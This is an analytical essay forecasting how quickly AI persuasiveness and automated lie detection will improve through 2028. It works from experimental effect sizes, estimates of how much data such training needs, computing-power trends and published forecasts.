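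Barnes guessed that persuading most people depends more on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and a show of empathy and shared identity than on careful argument. In the experiments, models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts. Written persuasion did improve quickly, but largely because of this use of facts, which Barnes had thought less important.

Barnes also estimated the chances of three scenarios more dramatic than a shift in policy opinions. In the most demanding one, people know they are talking to an AI system that may lie and fake evidence, yet for a few days afterwards about half of them trust it above all other sources. Barnes gave a 15% chance that $100 million of dedicated effort could achieve this at least a year before AI could plan over long periods. Barnes gave 30% each to two milder scenarios, one in which an AI companion influences its user as much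 as a charismatic partner would, and one in which people trust an AI assistant's advice more than their friends'. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up", and no published experiment seems to have tested any of the three scenarios directly.

### The case for slow growth

Sceptics start from the way models learn:

1. Models get almost no practice at influencing people. They learn about people from text and from reward models, which may teach them to predict what someone will do but not how to change it.
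2. Good data on successful persuasion are expensive.
3. Cheap substitutes, such as practice on other AI systems, teach the wrong lessons.

If all this is right, even very advanced models could remain socially unskilled.

Predicting people and changing what they do are different skills. Suppose salespeople mostly offer discounts to customers who are about to leave. In transcripts of their calls, discounts will often come before a failed sale, even if every discount makes a sale more likely. A model trained only on the transcripts could wrongly infer that discounts put customers off. To measure the effect of discounts, someone has to offer them at random.

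The third premise also has good support. Simulated persuadees are persuaded by repetition alone, and negotiators trained against an imitation of people lost most of their gains against real people. The second premise is weaker, because a useful experiment can be run for tens of thousands of pounds.

The sceptics' conclusion still doesn't hold for written argument, because the models that beat the debaters recruited by Hackenburg and colleagues had no special training in persuasion. Wide knowledge and fast writing can evidently make up for a lack of practice. The sceptics' case is stronger for tasks where facts help less, such as bargaining over a salary or keeping someone's trust for a year.

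Large experiments have measured immediate changes of opinion tens of thousands of times, so the argument goes too far if it claims that nobody can measure persuasion at scale and that developers therefore cannot train models to get better at it. That claim is closer to the truth for ordinary chats, in which users don't rate their opinions before and after. A developer could search the records for people who stated a view, asked for counterarguments and later wrote that they were convinced. But people who left unconvinced often say nothing, and some who say they agree only want to end the conversation. The developer would have a skewed sample, like the recruiter who sees only the people hired. Asking a random sample of users for their opinion before and after a chat would be much better, as long as most of them answered.

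### Combining the best human persuaders

Another argument for fast growth is that different human persuaders succeed with different people. Perhaps most people would give in to some salesperson, politician or cult leader, even though no single persuader could win over everyone. An AI system that had all their skills and knew which to use on whom would be more persuasive than any one of them.

For this to work, persuaders must differ a lot in skill or in the people they can persuade, and the system must identify which approach suits a listener. There is little sign of large differences in skill in the experiments. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 percentage points, below the average for AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a less than 0.1% chance that a new persuader from any of their groups would exceed AI's average.

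Using personal information to match the approach to the listener has also brought little so far, 0.4 pp on average. This could mean that listeners respond much alike, or that models are bad at telling them apart. The formula given earlier for choosing among candidate replies applies here too. Suppose a persuader has eight approaches, and each listener's response to them varies with a standard deviation of 3 pp. If the persuader's predictions of these responses have a correlation of 0.1 with the actual ones, choosing the most promising approach gains 1.42 × 0.1 × 3 ≈ 0.4 pp. Perfect predictions would gain 4.3 pp. The 3 pp is invented, but the example shows that a small gain today does not rule out a larger one if models learn to read people better.

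The human persuaders in these experiments had about 14 minutes and communicated by typing, so we can infer little from them about what a cult leader can do in a year. But cult leaders' success may also depend a good deal on finding receptive people. Someone who approaches 10,000 strangers and wins over one in a thousand will have ten devoted followers, and outsiders will notice their devotion more than the 9,990 people who weren't persuaded. An AI system with the same success rate would gain 10,000 followers by talking to ten million people, without being any more persuasive.

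### Resistance to manipulation

Barnes also gives an opposing evolutionary argument. Our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation. If natural selection favoured both abilities, a stranger should have no easy way to get people to do something important after a short conversation. The small effects of most political campaigns fit this, as does the failure of attempts, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, to develop extreme methods. Barnes adds that MKUltra does not seem to have been especially well run, so its failure is weak evidence.

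A shift of 13 percentage points in opinions on British policy doesn't contradict the argument, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey, and little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that outside the laboratory, being wrong has more serious consequences and people hear competing views.

Defences that evolved among people may not work as well against a machine. No human stranger could type as many factual claims as an AI does, and people rarely notice the false ones. But they can learn to notice them, as the quiz takers who caught Claude in a false argument did.

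The argument is also about influence by strangers. Friends and partners influence people far more, and Barnes notes that this kind of influence is limited by the time one person can spend on another. An AI companion has no such limit, and according to Bengio and colleagues, tens of millions of people already use one. Trust built over months might overcome defences that work well in a first conversation, though nobody has yet tested this.

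### The conditions for learning, task by task

The five conditions from the research on human expertise give different answers for different tasks.

| Task | Cue validity | Accuracy of feedback | Delay | Volume | Freedom to experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing opinions immediately | Fair: claim density predicts which approaches work | Good in surveys, poor in ordinary chats | Minutes | Tens of thousands of conversations so far, millions affordable | High |
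| Changing opinions for months | Mostly unknown | Good, but only for people who answer again | Months | Thousands so far | High, but each round is slow |
| Changing behaviour | Uncertain: effects on opinions are a poor guide | Exact for clicks and donations, missing for individual votes | Seconds to years | Vast for clicks, small for purchases | High for ads, lower for costly decisions |
| Negotiation | Good if the other side reveals its priorities | Exact in simulations, partial in real deals | Minutes in simulations, up to years in real deals | Unlimited in simulations, limited with people | High in simulations, costly in real deals |
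| Lie detection | Weak for most statements, better with good questions | Exact in some experiments, missing or biased in most real cases | Seconds to never | Large for staged lies, small for verified real ones | High in experiments, limited in police work |

Training on feedback should bring the fastest progress in changing opinions immediately, because immediate change best meets the conditions. But immediate change is less valuable to a campaign than change that lasts until election day. A developer that wants lasting change will be tempted to train on immediate change and hope that the resulting skill also produces lasting change.

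Negotiation seems to come close to meeting the conditions for fast growth in AI skill, but only in simulations, and what an AI learns there may not carry over to dealing with people. Lie detection is furthest from meeting them, because its best feedback comes from staged lies.

### How many conversations it takes to learn something

Suppose a persuader wants to know which of two tactics works better. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the persuader has to try each tactic in about

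*n* = 16*σ*²/*δ*²

conversations, where *δ* is the true difference between the tactics and *σ* is the standard deviation of listeners' changes of opinion for all other reasons. With *σ* = 20 points and *δ* = 1 pp, *n* is 16 × 400 = 6,400 for each tactic, or 12,800 in all.

The assumed *σ* of 20 points fits the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 1,081 conversations held by coached debaters with 1,396 held by the restricted AI, and the margin of error of about 1.65 percentage points implies a *σ* of about 21.

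The median canvasser has about 10,000 conversations in a career. If a canvasser spent all of them comparing the two tactics, using each 5,000 times, the chance of a significant result would be about 70%. This assumes that every listener gives an opinion before and after the conversation, which people on doorsteps don't do. A developer could run the same comparison in an afternoon if enough users agreed to take part, or pay about £36,000 for it at the rates used earlier.

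Other outcomes need more data.

| Outcome | Assumed *σ* | Difference to detect | Number needed for each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion immediately after a conversation | 20 points | 1 pp | 6,400 conversations |
| Opinion months later, if 14% of the difference remains | 20 points | 0.14 pp | 327,000 conversations |
| Donation from a £1 bonus | 40 pence | 1 penny | 25,600 conversations |
| Accuracy of lie detection | 50 points | 1 percentage point | 40,000 statements |

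The donation figure uses a standard deviation of 40 pence, which is roughly what the margins of error in the fundraising experiment imply. For lie detection, each verdict scores 0 or 100, so the standard deviation is close to 50.

Measuring lasting change takes about 50 times as many conversations as measuring immediate change, because halving a difference quadruples the number required, and 1/0.14² ≈ 51. Only about 69% of the participants in the policy experiments answered a second time, which would raise the requirement to about 476,000 conversations for each tactic.

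The 14% is the share of AI's whole effect that remained, and a difference between two tactics may fade at a different rate. AI's lead over human persuaders kept about 27% of its size (1.5 of 5.6 pp), which would make the data requirement 14 times as large instead of 51. The confidence interval for that lead allows anything from about 5 to 125 times. Some effects last much longer. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect persisted two months later. If a difference between tactics fades little, a developer has to wait for the results but needs hardly any extra data.

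The 30 million conversations in Barnes's budget would be enough for about 2,300 comparisons of immediate effects, or about 46 comparisons of effects that had shrunk to 14% of their initial size, leaving aside the cost of follow-up surveys. A 100-point scale has no room for 2,300 improvements of 1 percentage point each, so a developer with that much data would soon run out of better tactics to test and be limited by the model's ability to come up with new ones. For lasting change, the amount of data could remain a limit for longer.

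Real training is more efficient than a series of two-way comparisons, because a single conversation can vary the tone, the length and the choice of facts, and a reward model can estimate all their effects together. But tactics can stop working, as features of political ads did between one election and the next, and then the developer has to learn again what works.

In lie detection, a machine has the extra advantage that it can apply two methods to the same statements, so only the statements on which they disagree affect the comparison. If the methods disagree on 10% of statements, about 8,000 in total are enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. However, it is difficult to know which of the 8,000 are lies. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth and the developer needs about 1.6 times as many statements. If 40% are wrong, the developer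 needs 25 times as many as with correct labels. More data can make up for random errors but not for biased ones.

### Extrapolating from computing power

Another way to forecast persuasion is to extend the trend in which models trained with more computing power persuade better. Developers also get more out of the same computing power every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this gain by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 standard tests into one scale of capability. Its central estimate is that reaching a given capability takes a sixth as much computing power each year as it did the year before.

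In the *Levers* experiments, ten times as much computing power went with a gain of 1.59 pp across all models but only 0.32 pp among those post-trained by their developers. If a sixfold gain in efficiency is worth as much as a sixfold increase in computing power, persuasion improves each year by

log<sub>10</sub>(6) × 0.32 ≈ 0.2 pp to log<sub>10</sub>(6) × 1.59 ≈ 1.2 pp.

This leaves out the growth of training runs. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, of which better methods accounted for about 0.30. On their scale, the whole rise is equivalent to a 26-fold yearly increase in computing power, which would add 0.5 to 2.3 pp a year. Because the relationship is logarithmic, even a hundredfold yearly increase in computing power would add only 0.6 to 3.2 pp a year.

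There are good reasons to distrust the conversion:

- The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Depending on which family of models Ho and colleagues used to calibrate it, the estimate ranged from no gain at all to 50-fold.
- Their tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A method that makes a model better at proofs may do nothing for its persuasiveness.
- Part of the progress on those tests came from new kinds of post-training, such as the methods behind reasoning models, whereas the *Levers* trend relates persuasion to computing power in pretraining.
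- Among models post-trained by their developers, the trend was too uncertain to rule out zero.

A single change in post-training could also outweigh a year or more of this trend. For example, one version of GPT-4o scored 3.5 pp higher than a version less than eight months older. At 11.8 pp, it also beat GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) and Grok-3 (9.1 pp), which probably used about 5 and 12 times as much computing power. OpenAI hasn't explained the jump, so we can't tell how often to expect another.

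Newer results fit slow growth better than a series of such jumps. In the policy experiments of 2025 and 2026, the effect of commercial models was about 13 pp, only a little above GPT-4o's in spring 2025. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, because the newer models all used the most effective strategy, while GPT-4o's figure is an average over eight strategies. The comparison is rough, since the issues and the length of the conversations differed and one of the "newer" models was a version of GPT-4o. Progress hasn't stopped, though, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently their best performer, ahead of older models.

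### Published forecasts

Few people have published numerical forecasts of AI persuasion. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in a post cited by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence. AI has since beaten experts in written conversation, but Altman gave neither a date nor a definition, so it is hard to say whether the prediction has come true.

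The clearest numbers are forecasts of how OpenAI would rate its models' persuasion risk. OpenAI used to rate this risk as low, medium, high or critical, and the rating was medium at the end of 2024. AI Digest asked forecasters whether OpenAI would report a high rating by the end of 2025 for a model without safety measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median answer of 40% in a survey with 421 respondents. On the forecasting website Metaculus, eight people also gave 40% (Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*), and ten people gave 41% in February 2025 (Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025)). This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Metaculus groups were tiny and may have seen the survey.

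We will never know who was right because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* quotes the company as saying it would deal with such risks in other ways, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Even a clear answer would have reflected OpenAI's judgement of risk more than the size of any effect.

The same forecasters gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its other three risk ratings, and all three went up. Their median forecasts for several technical tests were close to the actual scores. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people in AI, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were probably more inclined than most people to expect fast progress.

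No comparable forecast of AI lie detection seems to exist.

### Forecasts for persuasion

The forecasts below run to the end of 2028 and are judgements informed by the calculations above. Each probably has about a three-in-four chance of being right if its condition holds. The forecasts start from an effect of about 13 percentage points on policy opinions after a 14-minute written conversation with a paid participant.

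| If | Then | The forecast is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Developers improve general models without training them to persuade | The immediate effect reaches 13 to 18 pp | A repeat of the same test finds an effect clearly outside that range |
| A developer trains a leading model on a million or more before-and-after opinions from real people | The training adds 1 to 5 pp to that model's immediate effect | A randomised comparison with the untrained version finds a gain clearly outside that range |
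| A developer trains a model only on simulated persuadees | Less than half of the gain carries over to people | A test on people finds more than half of it |
| People have a single conversation about a policy | The effect after six months stays below 4 pp | A follow-up with little dropout finds 4 pp or more |

The first range extends the trend by two years, including the growth of training runs. The second is based on the gains measured so far, which range from 0.6 pp for choosing replies to 3.5 pp for OpenAI's unexplained change. This second range is the least certain of the four, because nobody has published the results of such training on a leading model. If the gain were 10 pp, the human record would have been a poor guide and the case for fast growth would be much stronger. A gain near zero would suggest that models already use most of the tactics that work on strangers in a short conversation.

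Even an immediate effect of 18 pp would leave a lasting change of only 2.5 pp if 14% of it remained. The 4 pp limit allows for somewhat better retention. It applies to policy opinions, not to beliefs such as conspiracy theories, where effects have lasted longer.

The largest gap in these forecasts is the effect of repeated conversations. Ten conversations would have a total effect of 19 pp if each added the 1.9 pp found at the follow-up, but the total might stay near 1.9 pp if the later ones only repeated what the listener had already heard. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one conversation or ten, and asked for their opinions six months later, would be more useful for measuring how persuasive AI companions can be than another contest with debaters.

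### Forecasts for lie detection

Automated lie detection starts from an average accuracy of about 74%, with equal numbers of lies and truths.

| If | Then, by the end of 2028 | The forecast is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Programs judge existing statements of a kind they have not trained on | Average accuracy stays below 80% | Programs average 80% or more across several new collections of verified statements |
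| People argue for opinions that they may not hold, without describing events | Accuracy stays below 65% | A program reaches 65% or more on such arguments from new writers and on new topics |
| AI chooses the questions and can check the answers against records | Accuracy exceeds 80% | AI interviewers in a randomised experiment score 80% or less |

The first two forecasts assume that the main obstacle to detecting lies is a lack of information in the statements. More computing power cannot recover signs of lying that aren't there, and a liar can use a chatbot to remove some of the signs that are there. If a program detected verified lies with accuracy clearly above the limits in these forecasts, that would show that earlier methods had missed useful signs, and accuracy could then rise quickly with more training data.

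The third forecast is more optimistic because questions can create new evidence. Human interviewers trained in the strategic use of evidence were right 85% of the time, and an AI interviewer could apply the same method to far more records. It would then be checking facts more than reading people, and language models have their clearest advantage in checking facts. The forecast applies only to suspects who don't know what the records contain.

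Real-world lie detection could also improve faster where an organisation creates its own ground truth. An insurer that investigates only suspicious claims never finds out about the lies it missed. If it thoroughly checked a random 10,000 claims, and 5% contained lies, it would have about 500 confirmed lies and 9,500 confirmed truths to learn from, including lies that no investigator would have suspected. Police can rarely establish the truth about a random sample of suspects.
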